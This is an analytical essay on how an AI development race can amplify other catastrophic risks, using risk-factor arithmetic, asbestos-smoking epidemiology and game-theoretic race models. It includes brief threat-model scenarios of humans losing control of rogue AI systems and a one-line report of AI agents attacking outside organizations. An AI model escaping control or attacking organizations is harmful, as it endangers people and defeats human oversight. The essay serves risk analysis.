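# How a moderate risk can contribute to catastrophe by amplifying other risks

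## What it means for one risk to contribute to another

A danger can cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse, either directly or through another danger. A large asteroid is a direct risk because its impact would kill people without first changing any other hazard. A breakdown of trust between two nuclear powers kills nobody by itself, but it contributes indirectly by raising the chance of nuclear war. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe, usually through several hazards at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a way to measure risk factors. A risk factor can look moderate if we count only the damage it does by itself.

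The standard example in artificial intelligence is a race between developers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI into four sources. Malicious use is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. An AI race is competition between companies or states that rewards building or deploying AI sooner than rivals. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that humans fail to control. After discussing each source separately, the paper describes the connections between them and sketches three scenarios.

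In one example, Hendrycks and colleagues ask readers to imagine a corporate race that compels companies to prioritize rapid development. A company cuts spending on information security, and one of its AI systems leaks, which makes it more likely that someone with harmful intentions will get the system and use it. Neither the race nor the leak injures anyone directly, but the race makes a leak more likely, and therefore also makes misuse more likely. If the extra security spending would not have stopped the leak, or if the attacker could have found an equally capable system elsewhere, then the race contributed little. Whether competition actually reduces security and whether a leaked model actually helps an attacker are empirical questions that Hendrycks and colleagues leave open at this point.

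In another scenario, an intense race and poor organizational safety lead a research team to mistake advances in general capability for advances in safety. More capable models arrive sooner, so researchers have less time to learn how to control them. The faster pace also adds to the competitive pressure, which further reduces the effort on control. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. Eventually a company releases a powerful system and humans lose control of it. In the remaining scenario, a military arms race makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so any loss of control would kill more people and could threaten human existence.

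Longer chains are easy to invent, but every added step needs its own support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain in which an AI race raises geopolitical risks and an authoritarian regime eventually carries out an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

### Causing a harm, making it likelier, making it worse

When people say that one risk "leads to" another, they may mean any of three things. "A causes B" is usually a claim about a particular event, for example that a particular leak gave an attacker the model and the attack would not have happened without it. "A makes B more likely" compares the probability of B in two situations that differ only in A. "A makes B worse" compares the size of the harm in those two situations, given that the harm occurs. Each claim depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would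 have happened if one factor had been different. The corporate scenario concerns likelihood, while the military scenario concerns severity and would hold even if the arms race did not change the probability of losing control.

One risk can make another more likely even if it probably didn't cause a particular instance of it. People often mistakenly reject the claim about likelihood because the claim about causation looks weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious attack is 2% in a slow market and 3% in a race, and that the race never prevents an attack that would otherwise have happened. If an attack then happens during the race, the odds are two to one that it would have happened anyway, even though the race raised the chance of an attack by half.

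PreventionWeb's *Systemic risk*, an explainer from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, distinguishes "triggering", in which one hazard sets off another, from "amplification", in which one hazard changes the likelihood or severity of another. This definition of amplification rightly includes reductions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that some interactions reinforce a disruption while others let institutions absorb or contain it. Two failures can also occur together without either one triggering or amplifying the other. For example, if several services run on the same AI model, a fault in the model can stop them all without any service causing another to fail. An analyst who sees only the timing may mistake this common cause for a chain of failures.

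Three more terms from disaster research overlap with these. A compound risk arises when independent hazards coincide and create new risks, as when countries in South and South-East Asia had to control COVID-19 during droughts, floods and cyclones. PreventionWeb's *Cascading risk* defines a cascading risk as the risk that one or more hazard events trigger later ones. In Texas in February 2021, for example, a cold wave caused the power grid to fail, which disrupted water, food and health services. Systemic risk is the potential for such effects to spread within and across connected systems, in the worst case until whole systems collapse.

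These terms are used loosely. Pescaroli and Alexander (2018), in *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, warned researchers against treating the concepts superficially, and UNDRR's *Briefing note on systemic risk* lists key attributes of systemic risk without prescribing a single definition. A corporate AI race fits none of the three terms well, because it is an ongoing condition and any cascade that followed would start with the leak.

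### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A contributing risk has to act on something, and risk analysts have a conventional way to divide up what it can act on. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, exposure as the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to hazards, and vulnerability as susceptibility to their damaging effects. They combine the terms for any given hazard:

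Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

In this equation, "hazard" means the hazard's severity and prevalence. The equation is notional, and the multiplication sign means only that the terms interact, so doubling the exposure does not necessarily double the risk. To calculate expected risk over several hazards, an analyst weights each by its probability. The owners of a chemical plant, for example, can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from populated areas, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

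An AI race can increase hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the hazard is an attacker with a leaked model, the leak increases the number of such attackers, and each is also more dangerous if the race has produced a more capable model by then. Exposure may also grow. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing speeds the embedding of AI in critical infrastructure before society can adapt, which would give an attacker more targets. They cite the precedent of algorithmic trading, which firms adopted for its speed before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers, and which contributed to flash crashes. Vulnerability rises when defences arrive late. Grey and Segerie give the example of 2022 and 2023, when language models that could generate misinformation and malware became widely available before robust countermeasures did.

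Where a factor belongs in the equation depends on whose risk the analyst is measuring. For the company, the thief is the hazard, the number of people and machines that can reach the model is the exposure, and weak security is the vulnerability. For the public, the same weak security increases the hazard, because it lets more attackers get the model. Either view works, but an analyst who switches between them partway through will count the same cut to the security budget twice, once as vulnerability and once as hazard.

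Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the equation by dividing by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. A race could also lower this ability by leaving governments no time to prepare. They add that the ability to cope may be zero after a loss of control over a strong AI system, which would make the risk limitless. The same is true by definition of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Dividing by zero doesn't produce an estimate, so the result is better read as a reminder that there would be no second attempt.

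### Causes without a direct line to the harm

The equation deals with one hazard at a time, and the corporate scenario follows a single chain of events. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against expecting every contribution to work this way. They object to requiring each piece of safety work to show how it directly reduces risk. To meet that requirement, a researcher starts from a failure, reasons backwards to a "root cause", and shows that the work removes it. This procedure assumes linear causation, in which one event sets off a sequence that ends in the failure. It therefore leaves out other features of complex systems, such as feedback loops, causes that matter only in combination, and properties that emerge from the interaction of many parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is more fruitful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than to look for the one that was ultimately responsible.

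Many of these factors are diffuse, meaning that they don't correspond to any single failure. They include safety culture (the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety), the cost of adding safety features, a safety team's staff and computing budget, and competitive pressure, which can lead teams to cut corners or ignore troubling signs. In alarm fatigue, for example, operators who have seen too many false warnings begin to ignore the real ones. Better monitoring tools reduce this fatigue without repairing any particular fault, and the benefit comes later, when an alarm is real.

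Similar reasoning led Hendrycks and colleagues a year later to favour broad interventions alongside narrow technical ones.

The argument shows that a factor can matter without directly causing a failure, but not that any particular factor does. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers safety culture the most important thing to fix, but they give no measurement of its effect. Without a further test, almost any feature of a company or a society could count as a contributor to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* provides a reasonable test. Cyber incidents, misinformation and military errors all happen without advanced AI, so the analyst must establish how AI changes their likelihood, scale, speed, dependencies or controllability in a specified setting. An assessment of civilizational harm must also explain which barriers could contain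 the harm and what responses remain possible.

Disaster researchers have had a similar dispute. Bahmani (2026), in *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, describes Kelman's objection that searching for neat causal chains can obscure the long-term vulnerabilities that lead to disasters. Bahmani accepts the correction but replies that looking only at vulnerability makes it hard to identify the specific failures through which it takes effect. The same is true of AI, where "competitive pressure" explains little unless someone can name a decision it changed.

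### Structure, beside accidents and misuse

Uber's engineers made such a decision before one of the company's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. The engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

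Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the case to argue against the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, where a system behaved in unintended ways or a person misused one. The remedies then address only that step, for example by making engineers more careful or placing tighter restrictions on criminals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which considers how environment and incentives shape what people do. It assumes that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

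Existing incentives can make an AI system more dangerous, as they did in the Uber case, and AI can also change the incentives. If AI helped one state to track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might doubt that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to escalate early. A resulting war might involve no AI, yet AI would have made it more likely. The authors say it remains to be seen whether this scenario is plausible. Their historical parallel is also disputed. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced all-or-nothing mobilization decisions in 1914 and so contributed to the First World War, though the railways worked as intended and nobody misused them.

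Later writers disagree about whether structure is a way of looking at any risk or a separate class of risks, and the choice affects how the race is classified. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a perspective. An accident or a case of misuse can have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists structural risks separately from misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It reserves the term for harms that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. An attack by a thief using a leaked model therefore counts as misuse, since the thief could have chosen not to attack. The race that made the leak more likely has no entry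 of its own under this classification, so the perspective is more useful for counting indirect contributions.

Grey and Segerie call factors that contribute to other risks "risk amplifiers" and include competitive pressure, accidents, corporate indifference, coordination failures and unpredictability. Their list mixes conditions, such as competition, with accidents, which are events and may themselves be the harm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "meta-risks" for risks that produce no bad outcome by themselves but combine simpler risks or transfer them to a whole system. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described the interaction of many AI agents as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk on its own.

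These names can make the phenomenon seem better established than it is. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. The risks it means come from agents that replace human operators and act faster and more alike than people do. There is at least some evidence for the effect of competitive pressure on developers, the Uber crash, but it killed one person and was very far from a catastrophe.

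## Calculating how much one risk adds to another

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, interviewed Ord about his book *The Precipice* (2020), and he explained there how to put a number on a risk factor. First estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe over the coming century as things stand. Then imagine pressing a button that removes the factor, and estimate the probability again. The difference is what the factor contributes:

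Contribution of F = P(catastrophe with F at its present level) − P(catastrophe with F removed)

We measure a risk factor's contribution in percentage points of existential risk, so we can compare it with a hazard such as an asteroid. Ord estimates that great-power war contributes about one percentage point over the century, far more than the direct risk from asteroids. Removing a factor also removes its consequences. Without the prospect of such a war, states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and Ord counts both effects. Some factors lower the probability of catastrophe, so their contribution is negative. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines these as security factors.

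Few real factors can be removed entirely. Two companies selling similar AI systems will always compete to some degree, so an analyst has to compare today's risk with the risk at the lowest level of competition that anyone could realistically reach, and say what that level is. The analyst can also compare today's risk with the risk at the worst plausible level, and the two results can differ greatly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% with competition at its minimum, 1.1% today and 3% at its maximum. Competition now adds only 0.1 percentage points, but it could add another 1.9, which an analyst who considered only removal would miss.

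The subtraction defines a risk's contribution but doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate it. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post by four participants in a red-teaming exercise, praises the book's mathematics of combined risks. It also objects that Ord's probabilities come from intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion, and that nobody has shown forecasts to be useful more than about five years ahead. Calculating a contribution requires two such forecasts, one of them about a world that no one will ever observe. Some of the error cancels when contributions are compared. Ord reached his figure for war by taking about a tenth of his total of one in six, so if the total is double what it should be, every contribution he derives this way is also doubled, and their order stays the same.

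### Why contributions do not sum to the total

If one hazard has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by itself and another has a 20% chance, the total risk depends on how the two are related. If they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. If they can never occur together, the total is 30%. If the less likely one occurs only when the other does, the total is 20%.

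Correlation also changes how much each hazard contributes to the total risk. If the hazards are independent, removing the smaller one lowers the total from 28% to 20%, so it contributes 8 percentage points, although its own probability is 10%. The larger one contributes 18. These contributions add up to 26 points rather than 28 because both hazards strike in 2% of possible futures, where removing only one would save nobody. If the smaller hazard strikes only when the larger one does, removing it does not lower the total.

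Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that contributions overlap in this way and need not add up to the total. Each figure is the reduction from pressing one button when no others have been pressed, so someone who presses two should not expect a reduction equal to the sum of their figures.

### The race, the security cut and the leak

In the corporate race described earlier, a company cuts security, its model leaks, and someone uses the leaked model in an attack. Every number in the following table is invented.

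| Event | Chance if the previous condition holds | Chance if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security cut (previous condition: a race) | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Leak (previous condition: a security cut) | 32% | 2% | 30 points |
| Misuse catastrophe (previous condition: a leak) | 4% | 0.2% | 3.8 points |

Without a race, the chance of a leak is 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02, which is 5%. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.002, or 0.39%. With a race, the chance of a leak is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.02, which is 20%, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.002, or 0.96%. The race therefore adds 0.57 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

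There is a shortcut, which is to multiply the three differences in the last column:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.038 = 0.0057

Under the product rule for chains, the effect of one risk on a later one is found by multiplying the effects at each step between them. A race raises the chance of a cut by 50 percentage points, and each cut raises the chance of a leak by 30 points, so the race raises the chance of a leak by 15 points. Each leak raises the chance of a catastrophe by 3.8 points.

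If the race also carries a direct risk of 0.1%, its indirect contribution is nearly six times as large. But this comparison depends entirely on the invented numbers, and it reverses if one link is weak. If a leaked model barely helped attackers, and the chance of a catastrophe after a leak were 0.3% instead of 4%, the race would contribute 0.015 percentage points through the chain, less than a sixth of its direct risk.

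Multiplying the probabilities themselves overstates how much a race adds to the risk of catastrophe. The product 0.6 × 0.32 × 0.04 gives 0.77%, which is the chance that a security cut, a leak and a catastrophe all happen during a race. This includes some harm that would have happened without the race, because some companies would cut security and leak their models anyway, and some attackers would succeed without a leak.

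The product rule also assumes that the race directly changes only the chance of a security cut, and that the cut matters only because it makes a leak more likely. Real races may well break these assumptions. If racing companies also build more capable models, a leaked one might carry a 6% chance of catastrophe instead of 4%. The chance of catastrophe in the race would then be 1.36%, and the race's contribution would rise to 0.97 percentage points. Rivalry could also make companies more careful with their secrets. Suppose that a cut made during a race led to a leak only 10% of the time, because the company protected its most valuable models and saved money elsewhere. The race would then contribute about 0.07 percentage points, which is below its assumed direct risk.

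So far the calculation covers only likelihood. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, a post about risks of suffering on a vast scale, Baumann (2019) also counts conditions that make a harm worse, such as poor governance that impedes the response to a disaster. We can include severity by comparing expected deaths. Suppose a misuse catastrophe would kill 10 million people in a slow market and 15 million in a race, where the attacker has a better model. Expected deaths then rise from 39,000 to 144,000. Of the 105,000 added deaths, 57,000 come from the higher probability at the old severity, and 48,000 come from the higher severity at the new probability. Including severity matters less for existential catastrophes, because the outcomes are about equally bad and most of the difference lies in the probability.

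### Whether long chains shrink to nothing

If a chain has four links, each with a strength of 0.3, their product is 0.0081, so the first event raises the probability of the last by only about 0.8 percentage points. With eight such links, the increase is less than 0.01 percentage points. A sceptic can therefore accept every link in a long chain and still think the first event adds little to the risk of the last.

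Ord has a related doubt about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters together do what neither would do alone. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Milder versions might each have a 1 in 10 chance, but the chance of both would still be only 1 in 100, and they would have to be severe enough to interact. Ord thinks such arguments can succeed only if the events are correlated. Amplification is one source of correlation. If the first disaster raised the chance of the second from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the chance of both would be 1 in 500, twenty times the figure for independent events. This argument would still need evidence that the first disaster has that effect.

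In the same conversation, Wiblin suspected that people like these stories because each added detail makes them more vivid, even though it also makes them less probable. Ord accepted that this could be right, but he was wary of this kind of explanation because someone who has read about cognitive biases can find one to attribute to any opponent.

The sceptic is right to multiply the probabilities of the links, but a chain with more links is not necessarily less likely. The number of links depends partly on how finely the analyst describes the events. An analyst can divide a link with a probability of 0.3 into two steps, the first with a probability of 0.5 and the second with a probability of 0.6 given the first, and the product is still 0.3. The product falls to 0.09 only if the analyst gives each step 0.3 out of habit.

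A moderate risk can add more to the chance of catastrophe if it acts through several paths. A race, for example, might reduce security, shorten safety testing and leave governments less time to prepare, and each of these could separately lead to catastrophe. Suppose that each path has four steps, each with a 30% chance of happening if the previous steps have happened. Each path then has a 0.81% chance of ending in catastrophe, and ten independent paths have a 7.8% chance that at least one does. If the paths share their first three steps, however, the total cannot exceed 2.7%, the chance that all three shared steps happen, no matter how many paths the analyst adds. A race might also prevent some harm, and a complete estimate would subtract that effect.

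Whether 0.8 points is "nothing" depends on the comparison. It is eight times Ord's best guess for the direct existential risk from climate change, which is 0.1% over the century. Koehler pointed out in the interview that the size of the risk being amplified matters too. Ord had considered a 1 in 20 chance that climate change becomes extreme enough to multiply another risk by ten. This would add less than 0.005 points to his 1 in 10,000 estimate for natural pandemics, but 1.5 points to his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. Nobody in the interview claimed that climate change has such an effect on engineered pandemics, and Ord's guess for its whole contribution as a risk factor was between 0.1 and 1 point. But because the same multiplier adds much more to a large risk than to a small one, an analyst should start with the risks that are already large.

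### When two causes add and when they multiply

There are no data on AI catastrophes with and without a race. Epidemiologists do have data on two causes of lung cancer, apart and together. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) studied asbestos insulation workers in a North American union, and the Surgeon General's *Asbestos-Exposed Workers* (1985) describes their method and results. From 17,800 members alive at the start of 1967, they analysed deaths up to the end of 1976 among men whose first exposure lay more than 20 years back. Smoking histories were available for 8,220 of them. The comparison group was 73,763 white men with no more than a high-school education and some history of other workplace dusts, fumes or radiation. The lung cancer death rates per 100,000 man-years were:

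| | No asbestos work | Asbestos work |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11.3 | 58.4 |
| Smokers | 122.6 | 601.6 |

Asbestos alone added 47.1 deaths to the background rate of 11.3, and smoking alone added 111.3. If the two effects simply added up, smokers who worked with asbestos would have died at a rate of 11.3 + 47.1 + 111.3, or 169.7. They died at more than three times that rate. Asbestos alone multiplied the background rate by 5.17, and smoking alone multiplied it by 10.85. The product of these ratios is about 56, close to the observed ratio of 53.24 for smokers who worked with asbestos.

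Whether the two causes interact therefore depends on the scale. On the additive scale, which compares differences in rates, they interact strongly, since asbestos added 47 deaths among non-smokers and 479 among smokers. On the multiplicative scale, which compares ratios, they hardly interact, because asbestos multiplied the death rate by about five in both groups. A teaching page from VCU, an American university, usefully shows both the differences and the ratios. The additive scale is the one to use when deciding whom to protect first, because it measures the number of extra deaths. Ord's measure is additive for the same reason.

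The lung cancer death rate for non-smoking asbestos workers is uncertain because only 891 of the men had never smoked regularly, and just four of them died of lung cancer according to their death certificates. By a standard statistical calculation, a count of four is compatible with a true average of about 1 to 10, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 16 to 150 per 100,000. Even at 150, adding the risks would predict a rate of about 260 among smokers exposed to asbestos, far below the observed 602. Multiplying them would predict anything from about 170 to 1,600. The study is therefore strong evidence against simple addition but only weak evidence that the risks multiply exactly.

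Two indices make it easier to compare studies. The synergy index is the excess relative risk from both causes together divided by the sum of the separate excesses, so it equals 1 when the effects add. The multiplicative index is the joint relative risk divided by the product of the separate relative risks, so it equals 1 when the effects multiply. The indices in the first row of the table are calculated from Hammond's ratios. The last two rows come from *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan, Lohitnavy and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 17 studies.

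| Data | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Synergy index | Multiplicative index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues (1979) | 5.17 | 10.85 | 53.24 | 3.73 | 0.95 |
| Meta-analysis, case-control studies | 1.70 | 5.65 | 8.70 | 1.44 | 0.91 |
| Meta-analysis, cohort studies | 2.72 | 6.42 | 8.90 | 1.11 | 0.51 |

The later estimates of the joint risk are much lower. In the cohort studies, it is only slightly more than additive and about half of what multiplication would give. Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers’ lung cancer death risk* reported on another study, of more than 2,000 asbestos workers. That study found a 5.2-fold risk for non-smokers, almost the same as the 1979 estimate. For smokers the risk was just over 28-fold, or 37-fold if they also had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos.

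Other evidence favours multiplying the risks from asbestos and smoking rather than adding them. Olsson, Vermeulen, Schüz and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, found that the joint effect in men was more than additive and not detectably different from multiplicative. A review, *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, cites an earlier analysis by Lee in which 30 of 31 datasets showed a more than additive effect, with no overall departure from the multiplicative model.

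Some of the apparent disagreement is about terminology. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (El Zoghbi, Salameh, Stücker and colleagues, 2017) reviewed seven studies that followed groups of workers. Six of these tested for a multiplicative interaction between asbestos and smoking, and none found one. This is consistent with Hammond, because a test for multiplicative interaction checks whether the combined risk differs from the product of the two risks, so it should find no interaction if the risks multiply. Two of the studies also found no additive interaction. A study can find neither kind of interaction when its data are too sparse to distinguish adding from multiplying.

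The joint effect probably arises because asbestos and smoking amplify each other's harm at different stages. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that carcinogens from smoke can stick to asbestos fibres, which carry them into cells in high concentrations, and that smoke may make it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres. The review adds that scientists don't fully understand the mechanism.

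The effects of two causes tend to add when the causes act on separate paths to a harm, and to multiply when they act on successive steps of one path. In the invented race example, suppose a more capable model doubles the chance of catastrophe after a leak from 4% to 8%. The better model then raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 0.39% to 0.59% without a race, and from 0.96% to 1.76% with one. The increase is 0.8 percentage points in a race, compared with 0.2 otherwise, because a race produces four times as many leaks. An analyst who added the separate effects of the race and the better model would predict a 1.16% chance of catastrophe instead of 1.76%.

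### Why shares of blame can exceed 100%

Smokers exposed to asbestos died of lung cancer at a rate of 601.6. If they had not smoked, the rate would have been 58.4, so smoking accounts for 543.2 of the 601.6, or 90%. If they had not worked with asbestos, the rate would have been 122.6, so asbestos accounts for 479.0, or 80%. The two shares add up to 170%.

Neither share is wrong. We can divide the 601.6 deaths into four parts:

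| Source of the deaths | Rate per 100,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 11.3 | 2% |
| Asbestos without smoking | 47.1 | 8% |
| Smoking without asbestos | 111.3 | 18% |
| Extra deaths when both are present | 431.9 | 72% |

Removing either cause prevents the extra deaths in the last row, so both shares include them. If the workers had given up smoking first, the death rate would have fallen by 543.2, and removing the asbestos afterwards would have lowered it by only 47.1. In the reverse order, the reductions would have been 479.0 and 111.3. Both orders prevent the same number of deaths, but the joint part counts toward whichever cause is removed first. Making the shares total 100% requires a rule for dividing that part, and the death rates don't determine which rule to use. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* similarly divides the 53-fold risk and concludes that the interaction can't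 be split into a smoking part and an asbestos part.

The invented race works in the same way. Removing the race would lower the chance of catastrophe from 0.96% to 0.39%, a reduction of 59%. Removing every leak would lower it to 0.2%, a reduction of 79%. These shares total 138% because most of the harm that a race adds also requires a leak. Removing either cause prevents harm that needs both, so that harm counts toward both shares. The shares sum to less than 100% when either cause is enough for the harm, as with the two independent hazards of 10% and 20%, because removing one leaves the other in place.

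A share of this kind describes a population of cases, but courts have often applied it to a single case. The usual formula is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. A doubled risk gives 50%, which some lawyers have treated as an even chance that the exposure caused a particular person's cancer. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who objected that this probability can't be calculated from the relative risk alone. An exposure may, for example, bring forward an illness that would have come later anyway.

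The formula gives the same 59% for the race. If races never prevented catastrophes, that would be the chance that a particular catastrophe was due to the race. The result also depends on the period measured. Suppose that a race brought a catastrophe forward from 2060 to 2035. Over the century, the period Ord uses, the race would contribute nothing, because the catastrophe would have happened by 2100 anyway. But it would account for the whole event if we counted only up to 2040.

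## Why competition can weaken safeguards, and when it does not

The worked example above assumed that a race makes a company 50 percentage points more likely to cut security, but that figure was invented. Game theorists have worked out when rivals would give up safety for speed. It is harder to establish whether real developers do so. Most of the evidence consists of developers' own policies, journalists' reports, and what developers did after AI agents attacked outside organizations in July 2026.

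### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%, however careful the losers were.

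A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

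Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same decision and choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one race in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

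s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would still win half the time, but no race would end in disaster and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. Neither team can secure this outcome alone, because when one is fully safe, the other gains by being slightly less safe. Grey and Segerie describe the same problem among companies, which all end up investing less in safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same positions in the race.

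The risk is higher when both teams know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.2, and would do so because an almost 20% chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore cuts its own safety level to 0.3. To overtake it now, the rival would have to abandon all precautions, leaving no chance of success, so it would gain nothing by winning. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average safety level is also one third and the risk is 67%.

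The next table gives the risk of disaster for several cases, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

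In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. More enmity makes it more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) set to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

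The zeros in the table are cases in which teams compete to be first and still take every precaution, because cutting corners gains them too little. So this model, which later authors often cite for the claim that racing reduces safety, supports that claim only under certain conditions.

The model also assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. In it, every precaution slows a team down, and no customers, courts or regulators reward careful teams. Its safety scale has no real-world unit, so a risk of 67% in the model is not an estimate of real-world risk. The model may also be too optimistic. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm, including the one that caused it. A company whose leaked AI model is used against strangers may lose much less than the victims do, and would then have even less reason to be careful.

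Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but this could create another danger by reducing competition. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### When a safer technology leads to more risk

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. As long as either firm continues, there is some chance per year of a disaster that ends all profits for both. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm therefore stops when the chance of disaster over a short period is larger than the percentage by which progress in that period would raise its profits.

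Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, they will take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of progress initially raises a monopolist's profits by 12%, and that this gain shrinks by one percentage point a year. For a company with an equally advanced rival, the gain shrinks by only two thirds of a point a year, because falling behind is costly.

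| Chance of disaster per year | Monopolist stops after | Total risk | Two firms stop by | Total risk if they go that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 18% | 3 years | 26% |
| 6% | 6 years | 30% | 9 years | 42% |
| 1% | 11 years | 10% | 16.5 years | 15% |

Safety research that cut the yearly danger from 10% to 6% would raise the total risk, because the firms would continue for three times as long, but a cut to 1% would lower it. The race adds as much as 12 percentage points of risk in the middle row and only 5 in the last, so the harm from competition depends on how dangerous the technology is to begin with.

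In the middle row, the firms take more risk but also end up with more advanced technology. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) makes a similar point with a different model, in which fast, unsafe development can be better for the whole population when the risk is low compared with the speed gained. This is a reasonable defence of racing to develop many ordinary products, but a poor one when the possible disaster is an existential catastrophe.

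Theorists disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms race however large the catastrophe would be, because everyone would suffer it and the winner gains a sizeable advantage. A firm that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway does not protect itself by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop when the danger is high, provided each believes the other will stop too.

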